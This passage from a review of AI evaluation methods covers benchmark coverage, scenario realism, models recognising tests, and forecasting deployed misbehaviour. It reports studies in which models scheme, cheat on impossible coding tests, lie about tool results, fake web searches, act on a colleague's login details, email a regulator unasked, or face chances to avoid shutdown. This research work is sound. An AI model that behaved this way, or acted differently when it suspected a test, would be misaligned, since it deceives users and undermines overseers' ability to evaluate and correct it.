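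Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the instructions for each task, along with both trees, and asked it to identify every branch that the task involved. They didn't do this for all 72,342 tasks. For the large benchmarks, they drew tasks in small batches until new ones added little, which left 10,288. They then calculated coverage:

coverage = (number of different branches that at least one task reaches) / (number of branches in the tree)

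Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. These percentages equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 detailed skills, so Wang and colleagues seem to have counted domains at the broadest level. Skill coverage is higher partly because many occupations use the same skills. For example, looking up a price and looking up a court ruling both count as getting information.

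A large benchmark can cover fewer domains than a small one. WebShop, which tests online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of domains, while GDPval has 220 professional tasks and covers 47.8%.

Coverage can also hide a very uneven distribution of tasks, since one task is enough to cover a branch. The benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law 0.3%. The benchmarks mostly tested skills in getting information and working with computers, and rarely tested interacting with other people.

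This imbalance can make an overall score misleading. If sₖ is an agent's success rate on tasks of type k, and wₖ is that type's share of the work in actual use, the agent's overall success rate in use is:

S = Σ wₖsₖ

Suppose a benchmark has 90 programming tasks, of which an agent solves 80%, and 10 management tasks, of which it solves 30%. The agent scores 75%. In a company where work is split evenly between programming and management, its success rate would be 55%, even if every task in the benchmark were realistic. Someone who knows the company's split can correct the score by weighting the two success rates accordingly, but only if the ten management tasks are typical of management.

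The results also depend on how reliably GPT-5 mapped the tasks. Wang and colleagues describe the manual check in two ways. Their main text reports 90 examples and two human annotators, with agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix reports 20 examples from each benchmark and three annotators, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The figures are similar, but it isn't clear which check produced the headline result. At least in the appendix's version, annotators judged branches that the model had already chosen, and people may accept a reasonable suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves. If GPT-5 usually chose computing for ambiguous tasks such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing, it would exaggerate the imbalance. Still, errors of about one in ten couldn't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one for management.

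A more basic question is what benchmarks should represent. Wang and colleagues compare them with human employment, which is a sensible standard for judging whether AI could do most people's jobs. But if a company uses agents almost entirely for programming, a programming benchmark may represent that use very well. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a task can be relevant to an occupation without matching the scope and complexity of the real work. About 27% of the tasks they mapped needed only one skill, and few jobs consist of such simple work.

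### Building scenarios from practice

Evaluators can also start with people who know the work. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University and tried on financial services.

Researchers wrote a worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad), and the measures of success. The entry for users includes people whom the system affects indirectly, such as a loan applicant whose loan officer uses it. The researchers sent the worksheet to 17 experts and discussed it with them in meetings of about an hour. The experts came up with six use cases, including defending against cyber attacks, writing credit memos and filing reports of suspicious activity.

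The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these into 107 scenarios. The model first wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each, then added the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a narrative of someone using the system and an objective for the evaluator. People reviewed the output after each stage and revised the prompts where necessary, and two team members checked every scenario. Reviewing the titles first is efficient because reviewers can drop an unrealistic banking scenario before the model adds convincing detail to it.

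This method can produce realistic tasks that a benchmark designer wouldn't think of, but it doesn't show how common those tasks are. The experts chose what they considered their top use cases, generally those that could have a large effect on the organisation. All six were internal, perhaps because the experts were reluctant to discuss systems that deal with customers. Several experts came from very large institutions. Each use case received about the same number of scenarios, however often it occurs. Choong and colleagues also wrote a rubric for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use, but haven't yet formally tested it with experts.

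To turn a scenario into an evaluation, someone still has to build the environment and write the scoring rule, which can be the harder part. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk on the institute's simulated networks, Ghanem criticised public hacking challenges for being too simple and for poorly representing the monitoring that real defenders do. He described custom networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. More than a year later, the simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed still had no active defenders.

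Usage records, like those Souly and colleagues used, have different gaps from expert interviews. They show what people ask for and how often, but they can't include work that nobody has yet given to an AI system. An evaluator who has both can use the records to estimate how common each task is and the interviews to identify tasks the records leave out.

### Ratings of realism

Evaluators can ask people to rate how realistic their scenarios are. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) recruited 100 people with specialised knowledge of AI to rate 100 scenarios from a test of how models behave under pressure. Five people rated each scenario on scales from 1 to 5, and the average scores were 3.86 for plausibility, 3.91 for naturalness, 4.17 for how well the scenarios tested the intended behaviour, 4.23 for relevance and 4.35 for clarity.

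Petrova and Burden average all five scores to get an "overall realism" of 4.10. Plausibility and naturalness, which average about 3.9, are better measures of realism, because a scenario can be clear and important without resembling anything that really happens. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility score partly to deliberate attacks on the model, which they included to test its limits.

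Averages can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 have the same average as five ratings of 4, but the person who gave the 1 might be the only one who knows the job. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Petrova and Burden report an alpha of 0.73, but it comes from a separate study in which people scored the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show that people agreed about realism.

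Models can rate many more scenarios at much lower cost. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used the model Qwen3-32B to rate 200 scenarios from a benchmark of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. The rubric separates plausibility (whether a scenario fits real-world norms and practices) from feasibility (whether an agent could do the task with the tools provided). The average rating was 3.21 out of 4. Qwen3-32B was also one of the three models that wrote the scenarios, so it was partly rating its own work.

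People then rated 40 of the scenarios, checking tools and workflows against outside references where necessary. They gave high ratings to the plausibility of the environment (3.83) and the agent's role (3.88), but a rating of only 2.70 to the task's solvability. Low solvability would be a serious flaw in a capability evaluation, because failing an impossible task doesn't show that an agent lacks an ability.

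Even perfect realism ratings wouldn't make a set of scenarios representative. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of the models they tried appeared to scheme in it. Every scenario they kept could be plausible, but the share in which a model schemes would still be a poor estimate of how often models scheme in ordinary work. Raters see one scenario at a time and judge whether it could happen, not how often it does. Adding detail can make a scenario more convincing but less probable, because more things have to be true at once. A judge who compares test transcripts with real ones has more evidence, but the real transcripts also need to be a representative sample.

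### When less realism is better

Evaluators shouldn't always make a test as realistic as they can. The best design depends on what they want to find out:

| Design | What evaluators can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks sampled from actual use | How often the system succeeds at its present work | How it handles rare events and new uses |
| Scenarios built with experts | How it does on work that experts consider important | How common that work is |
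| Stress test | Whether it copes with a rare or hostile condition | How often the condition arises |
| Clean task, with distractions removed | Whether it has a particular ability | Whether it can use the ability in ordinary conditions |

A stress test is unrepresentative on purpose. If one job in a thousand goes badly wrong, a random sample of 100 jobs has only about a 10% chance of including one. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, create difficult conditions deliberately. They take a task that an agent can solve, work out what its solution assumes about the environment, and make one assumption false. For example, they might make the folder where the agent saves its work read-only. The instructions and scoring stay the same, the agent isn't told about the change, and the task is still solvable. The drop in the success rate is the adaptation gap:

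Δ = P(base) − P(novel)

On tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 75.9% to 46.6% when the tasks were changed to include a surprise, while Kimi-2.6's fell only from 73.8% to 61.4%. This difference could hardly have been predicted from their scores on the ordinary tasks. Which model would do better in use depends on how often such surprises occur, so a stress test can't predict success in use without that information. If the tasks and changes were otherwise typical, Kimi-2.6 would overtake GPT-5.4-mini once more than about one job in eight contained a surprise, though the exact figure isn't reliable because there were only 87 pairs of tasks.

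Singh and colleagues also kept only changes that broke the original reference solution and that GPT-5.5 overcame at least once. The average drop in success rate therefore overstates the effect of an arbitrary change in the environment. The selection probably also favours GPT-5.5, whose success rate fell by just 9.1 points.

Greater realism can remove the condition that an evaluator wants to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a model revise each step of a simulated scenario to make it look more like real use. As realism rose, the scenarios matched the evaluators' instructions less closely. In the original versions, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents showing wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down, and no person it could reach. The more realistic versions never combined those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through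 the normal channels instead. That may be a better guide to its usual behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the rare combination arose. Realism also improved in the scenarios that still matched the instructions, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

Clean tasks can help identify why an agent failed. If an agent fails to complete a realistic week of accounting work, the cause could be poor arithmetic, a missing file or a misunderstood email. A set of isolated calculations can show whether arithmetic was the problem. Clean tasks are also easier to repeat under the same conditions, which helps when comparing models.

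Making a test easier than real life can also help rule out a danger. If a model can't break into an undefended network, even with a good harness and many attempts, it is unlikely to break into the same network with defenders. Failure in a realistic test with defenders would be less informative, because the model might still be dangerous to weaker targets. But success against an undefended network shows much less about whether the model could break into a defended one.

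Simplifying a test is reasonable as long as the claim about the result is equally limited. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark designers record four things: the work the benchmark represents, the conditions of the test, what the finished work must contain, and which parts of it the score checks. Leaving a requirement out of the score is a flaw if the task or the benchmark's claim includes it. The APEX-SWE task required the agent to upload the table of users, so not checking the table's contents is a flaw in the evaluation. A GDPval task on managing grants doesn't require the agent to obtain sign-off or archive the file, although a real grant office would need both. Its score can still be valid for the work it covers, but it doesn't show that the agent can run the office.

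## Testing whether an evaluation can be told apart from real use

An AI model can act only on what it sees, such as its instructions, files and tool responses. If all of this looks the same in a test as in real use, the model has no basis for behaving differently. An evaluator can check how close a test comes to this by giving a judge, usually another AI model, transcripts from both and asking which came from the test. If a capable judge can't tell them apart, the evaluator has one less reason to doubt the test's result.

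Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. In a capability evaluation, the main danger is that a model recognises the test and hides a skill. But a recognisable test can mislead evaluators even if the model isn't hiding anything. For example, an agent might come to rely on features that all its tests share, such as tidy files and clear instructions, and then fail at a company that has neither.

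*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness may be several loosely related phenomena. Experiments suggest that detecting a test can be partly independent of acting differently because of it, so a model that recognises every test may still behave normally in all of them.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In their case study for the UK AI Security Institute, Souly and colleagues had a model search other models' answers and reasoning for such remarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, while an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made them in 12.7% and 17.1%.

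These rates tend to understate awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. GPT-5's rate was zero, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. The testing tool can also lower the rate. Petri can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious and try another approach, so an evaluator who counts only the remarks in the final version will miss some. But a model that mentions a possible test doesn't always believe it is in one. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

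Evaluators can also show a model a single finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites research in which frontier models did better than chance at this but worse than a simple human baseline, although newer models may have passed that baseline. A model may also be too ready to answer "test". When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

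In a paired comparison, the judge sees a test transcript beside a real one, is told that there is one of each, and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test transcript. Because the judge has to choose one transcript from each pair, a general tendency to label transcripts as tests doesn't affect the result.

Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test may overstate how aware it is of being tested while it works. The model acting as judge learns from the question that a test is possible, can read the whole transcript, and, when transcripts are shown in pairs, can compare the test with a real example. An agent in the middle of a task usually has none of these advantages. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to identify tests when prompted as probably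 closer to an upper bound. The true level could still be higher, because the judge could miss a clue that the tested model would notice.

### What a judge's accuracy implies

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much the contexts in a test differ from those in actual use. If P(x) is the probability of context x in the test and Q(x) is its probability in use, then:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

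TV is 0 when the two sets of contexts are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses it to work out the limits of software that detects AI-written essays, which is the same statistical problem. If a judge sees one transcript at a time, and half of them come from the test, then:

best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2

A judge reaches this accuracy by answering "test" whenever a context is more common in the test than in use.

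TV also limits how much a model's behaviour can differ. Suppose the chance that a model does something, such as refusing a request or giving the right answer, depends only on the context. Then:

|rate in the test − rate in use| ≤ TV

The rate of a behaviour differs most between the test and real use when the model always shows the behaviour in contexts that are more common in the test and never shows it in other contexts. Such a model sorts contexts exactly as the best judge would when trying to tell the test from real use.

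*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simulated world that illustrates both formulas. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the test, but only half the time in use. If nothing else differs, TV is 0.5. A judge that answers "test" whenever it sees guardrails is right about every test and half of the real cases, or 75% overall. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing does so in none of the tests and half of the real cases, without needing any concept of a test. An agent that depends on the guardrails to find its way would also pass every test and then fail half the time in use.

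Evaluators don't know the value of TV, but they can infer a lower bound from a judge's accuracy. If a judge is right about 70% of single transcripts, the best possible accuracy is at least 70%, so TV is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The rate of a behaviour could then differ by 40 percentage points or more between the test and actual use, although it might not differ at all. If the judge is right only half the time, TV could still be large, because a better judge might succeed. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) makes the same point about telling real data from synthetic data, where any particular classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance.

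With few transcripts, even the lower bound is uncertain. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) describes how to subtract an allowance for chance from it. If a judge correctly identifies 35 of 50 test transcripts and 35 of 50 real ones, this method gives 95% confidence that TV is at least about 0.25.

Accuracy on pairs needs a different conversion, because a second transcript can give the judge more evidence. Suppose half of the test transcripts contain a feature found only in tests, half of the real ones contain a feature found only in real use, and the rest look identical. TV is again 0.5, and the best judge of single transcripts is right 75% of the time. Given a pair, one test and one real, the judge has to guess only when neither transcript has its distinctive feature. This happens a quarter of the time, so the judge is right 87.5% of the time.

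This is the highest accuracy in pairs that a TV of 0.5 allows. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which is about detecting AI-generated content, gives the general limit. It uses a standard measure called AUC, which equals the share of random pairs that a detector puts in the right order:

accuracy in pairs ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Solving for TV shows that a judge with accuracy A in pairs implies a TV of at least 1 − √(2 − 2A). The same accuracy therefore implies a smaller distance when it comes from pairs:

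| Judge's accuracy | Lowest possible TV, single transcripts | Lowest possible TV, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 62% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.80 |

These figures don't account for sampling error. They also reflect every difference between the two sets of transcripts, so a high TV could mean that the simulated tools look fake or that the test transcripts contain more legal work than the company's real ones.

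Small differences can add up over many transcripts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a detector can do better with several samples from the same source. If TV is 0.1 for one transcript, the best judge could identify the source almost with certainty from 1,000 independent transcripts that share it. A model that remembers a long series of test tasks might have a similar advantage over a judge that sees only one task.

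### Ordinary tasks and sabotage scenarios

In a case study, the AI Security Institute compared its staff's real coding sessions with two kinds of test, both run in the same simulated environment. One kind repeated tasks from those sessions. In the other, a model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Three Claude models tried to distinguish the tests from the real sessions.

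On the ordinary tasks, most of the models did worse than chance when they judged transcripts in pairs. The early version of Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% accuracy. When the models judged transcripts one at a time, they labelled the re-run tasks as tests about as often as they did the real sessions.

All three still judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real sessions. The high stakes and the sensitive subject often came up in their reasoning. Both kinds of test used the same environment, so it was probably the task that made the sabotage scenarios recognisable as tests.

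The design may have made the ordinary tasks easier for Opus 4.5 to identify. Sonnet 4.5 had done the work in all of the real sessions, but each judge saw test transcripts that it had produced itself. Opus 4.5 could therefore have used differences in how the two models write, and some of its 62% may be unrelated to the simulated environment. Sonnet 4.5 didn't have this clue because it had produced both sets of transcripts it judged. A bigger limitation is that the sessions came from a single organisation, so the near-chance results are weak evidence of whether the environment could be told apart from an ordinary company's.

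### The realism win rate and what it is compared with

Kissane and colleagues based the realism win rate on the institute's paired comparisons. They used it to test whether simulations improve when the simulator, the model that plays the user and the tools, is given real code, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model). In five scenarios, the simulator asked another model to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. With the added material, the average win rate over 50 runs rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

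They also examined the judge's reasoning in one scenario. With the real material, the judge was much less likely to call the test "too clean" and less likely to mention unrealistic users or artificial pressure. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a complicated codebase is harder to simulate consistently.

Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the originals. This may be because recognising the test never affected its behaviour, or because even the improved versions weren't convincing enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain about its situation. If so, raising the win rate to a third might barely change how the model behaves.

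Better materials alone did not make an implausible scenario realistic. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% with only the real materials, rose to 15.0% when Kissane and colleagues rewrote only the scenario, and reached 19.3% with both changes. A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, similarly reports that a tool made individual user messages harder to distinguish from real ones but did not make long conversations more realistic as a whole, because their narrative structure and harmful subject matter still distinguished them from real ones.

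The win rate also depends heavily on which real transcripts the judge sees. Kissane and colleagues used 25 of the first author's coding sessions and a separate set of 30 transcripts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, that included harmful requests and people in vulnerable situations. If all the real transcripts are routine coding, a judge can do well by picking whichever transcript looks more dangerous as the less realistic one. Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge the harmful transcript as less realistic even when both transcripts in a pair were real.

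They also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but found signs that the judge was looking for the odd one out, for example by noticing that it was longer than the rest. Pairing one test with one real transcript makes that harder, although a single difference in length or subject can still determine the judge's choice.

### Refining a test until it looks real

Ahlqvist and colleagues improved the simulator's behaviour instead of its materials. Before each step of a test, the simulator writes four possible actions. A copy of the tested model criticises each action and the simulator revises it, over two rounds. The copy then compares the revised actions in pairs, and the simulator takes the one that looks most like real use.

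Across 149 scenarios, this raised the realism win rate for all four tested models. The rate rose from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it stayed very low with Claude Opus 4.8 (2% before, 7% after) and GPT-5.5 (1% before, 6% after). By the paired formula, the lowest possible TV fell from 0.55 to 0.28 on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.80 to 0.63 on Opus 4.8, for which the tests clearly remained easy to recognise. The true TV may have fallen by less, or not at all, since a better judge might still find the remaining clues.

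The final judge was also a copy of the tested model, so the same kind of model criticised the actions, chose between them and scored the finished test. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to that model's judgements, and an independent judge would be a better check. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the judges' verdicts on realism.

A separate experiment with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shows why evaluators shouldn't aim for the highest possible win rate. Refinement raised the rate from 66% to 83%. Because a test can't be more realistic than real use, a rate that far above 50% means the judge can tell the transcripts apart but usually swaps their labels. Reversing its answers would make it 83% accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.42. The ideal is a win rate of 50% from a judge that has shown it can recognise less realistic tests.

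Refinement makes the tests follow the evaluators' instructions less closely. The effect was largest for tests written by GPT-5.5, whose average score for following the instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's own feedback seems to have caused this larger fall. It took the scenario's purpose into account in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 4.8 give the feedback instead, GPT-5.5's tests followed the instructions more closely again.

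The extra computing used for refinement could instead go on longer tests. In a comparison using roughly the same amount of computing, the simulator made several attempts at each scenario. This produced more worrying behaviour, but even the most realistic attempts had a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for refinement on the same scenarios. Evaluators looking for the worst a model might do would prefer the longer tests, while those worried that a model is hiding something would prefer the more realistic tests that refinement produces.

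Running the tested model in a real coding harness raised the win rate on a set of coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Many of these scenarios involved dramatic events, such as the model getting a chance to copy itself out of the company's systems.

To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 ordinary coding sessions from the user's first message and compared each with the original. With any single improvement, the win rate stayed below 20% on both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the judges were right more than 80% of the time even though the starting task was the same. This result is much less encouraging than the institute's. Stronger judges may explain the difference, but the method may too, because Souly and colleagues gave their simulator a summary of the whole task, not just the opening message.

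### Continuing real sessions

A simulator has to invent less when it starts from a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public coding sessions and had a model choose a natural place to cut each one. A simulator then continued the session for up to three exchanges with a different model. The simulator steered the conversation towards one of three situations in which an agent might exceed its instructions, such as finding a colleague's login details after its own had failed. The 100 sessions, three situations and three tested models gave 900 tests.

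To check whether realism fell after the cut, they took 90 of the tests and the ten real sessions behind them, and had a judge compare each with 30 other real sessions. The original sessions had an average win rate of 0.43, and the continued sessions had 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 1.5 points. Tests that the simulator built from scratch for the same three situations had a win rate of 0.29.

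The original, real sessions did no better than 0.42 with this judge. Without that comparison, 0.42 would look like a shortfall from the ideal of 0.5. Lim and Neo also included ten sessions with known misbehaviour among the 30, so that misbehaviour alone wouldn't identify a session as a test.

Ten sessions is a very small sample, and the judge read the real opening along with the simulated ending. Which session a test continued accounted for 92% of the variation in the tests' win rates. That fits Lim and Neo's explanation that a test inherits its realism from its opening, but it would also be true if the judge mostly ignored the ending. Showing the judge the same opening with the real and the simulated endings would be a harder test. A stronger judge might also help, because Lim and Neo used DeepSeek V4 Flash as both simulator and judge.

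The tested models rarely voiced suspicion. A search for signs of it found 5 of the 900 tests in which they seemed unsure whether the situation was real, and none in which they said outright that it was a test. The same search flagged 1 of the 100 real sessions. In one of the five tests, Kimi K3 described an identifier the simulator had made up as looking like a "fake mocked value". The models may also have noticed something that the search didn't look for. Claude had written the agent's side of every opening, and none of the tested models was Claude.

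A realistic continuation can fail to test anything. In some runs with the colleague's login details, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed them, so its good behaviour there isn't evidence of restraint. Lim and Neo accepted this because they didn't want to force the situation on the agent.

Evaluators could measure capability in the same way by cutting a session just before its hardest step and testing whether the agent can finish the job. They would need a working copy of the project at that point, because a model that simulates the tools can't reliably predict whether new code will run. Lim and Neo think such copies are feasible for their sessions, whose public records include the state of the code.

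### Different cues and the wrong task

Judges differ in which signs of a test they notice. Gemini 3 Pro was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to treat harmful conversations as tests, so the same scenario could seem realistic to one model and artificial to the other. A bank employee might see that a simulated loan file lacks a document the bank always requires, while a model might notice that an identifier looks made up. So even if experts find a test convincing, the model may not. If the concern is that a model will recognise the test, that model should be one of the judges, preferably alongside stronger models.

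The tested model's opinion isn't enough either, because a test can look real and still contain the wrong task. Suppose a company wants an agent to move its records to a new database, but the evaluator re-creates ordinary bug fixes so well that no judge can distinguish them from real ones. The result may be an excellent estimate of how well the agent fixes bugs, but it doesn't measure how well the agent moves records. A judge would expose the mismatch only if the real transcripts came from the database work, and those transcripts don't exist if the company hasn't started that work.

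Evaluators can also measure changes in behaviour directly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in contexts that look like tests and in contexts that resemble ordinary use, then comparing how often it shows the behaviour being measured. Comparing success rates, for example, would show whether the context affects the model's performance, without evaluators having to establish whether it had recognised a test. But evaluators usually have to construct the ordinary-looking contexts as well. If the model takes those for tests too, it may behave the same way in both contexts but differently in actual use.

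## Comparing evaluation results with what happens in use

Predictive validity is how well an evaluation result predicts what happens in use. Measuring it means recording a test result, measuring the corresponding outcome once people are using the system, and comparing the two. This is the most direct check on an evaluation. A test's realism is mainly a reason to expect accurate predictions, and that expectation can be wrong.

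A test can predict some aspects of real use and not others. Suppose three coding agents score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, and a company that tries all three accepts 20%, 30% and 40% of their work. The test ranked the agents correctly, but a manager who read the scores as acceptance rates would have expected twice as much usable work. If the next version of the best agent scores 85% but the company accepts only 35% of its work, the test has also failed to predict the direction of change.

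### Forecasting misbehaviour from replayed conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large comparison of forecasts with later use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. They draw conversations at random from recent use of an existing model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
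2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. They fix the list of behaviours and the instructions for the AI graders, then count how often each behaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, they use the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The study tested this approach on four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 behaviours, including disallowed content, such as hate, and deception or similar misconduct, such as lying about a tool's results. It excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to the remaining ChatGPT use.

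The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a new set on 20 April, so the forecasts weren't made entirely in advance. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

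These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
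| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple is impressive, because nothing in the earlier rate suggested it. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI gives the median as a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or about 7.

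### Better than the old test, but not than last time's rate

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already uses, consisting of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three model changes, they found 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

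Those percentages make the difference look larger than it probably is. Three of the six errors made by the older test, Challenging Prompts, concerned extremism, where it had recorded no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older test in 7 of 10. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. A developer also can't tell before a release which rates will change a lot, so shouldn't expect new forecasts to be 92% accurate.

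A simpler rival is to predict that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the last model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this rule, and it didn't. They scored each forecast rate p against the K cases observed in N replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

The loss is large when the forecast gave the observed count a very low probability. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Common behaviours weigh heavily in this score, and the simulation would have had the lower average loss if fabricated facts had been excluded.

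The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation evidently adds errors of its own, and when two models behave alike, these errors are larger than the differences it can detect.

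OpenAI employees wrote the study, chose the behaviours and used an OpenAI model as the grader, and outsiders can't repeat the work on private conversations. But Williams and colleagues also published results unfavourable to the method. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in their registered figures, both favouring the simulation, and reported only the corrected results in their main analysis. One correction reduced the number of behaviours for which the simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts from 8 of 9 to 6 of 9.

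### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real replies must come from the environment, and any difference between replays on the old and new conversations must come from the conversations. The two factors multiply:

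forecast / observed = (old replay / new replay) × (new replay / observed)

Differences between the test environment and real use accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging for developers, who can fix their software more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But GPT-5.4 was a close successor to GPT-5.2, so people probably used the two in similar ways. A much more capable model might attract quite different requests.

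Starting from real conversations also made the test hard to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether single transcripts came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. It often cited obvious clues in its reasoning, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. These rates imply that the total variation distance between traditional tests and real use is at least 0.93. The lower bound for the simulation is close to zero, although a better judge might still find differences.

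Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. In paired comparisons, a judge model mistook 49.5% of simulated sessions for the real one, up from 11.6%. They had tuned the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other, and both ran on GPT-5.4, so an independent judge might be better at spotting the simulations.

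### What replaying conversations leaves out

Deployment simulation estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a behaviour, not what the model can do at its best. In principle, it could also forecast capability, for example by predicting the share of users' coding jobs that a new model will finish. But the evaluator would need to know whether each job succeeded, and a grader usually can't tell that from the next reply.

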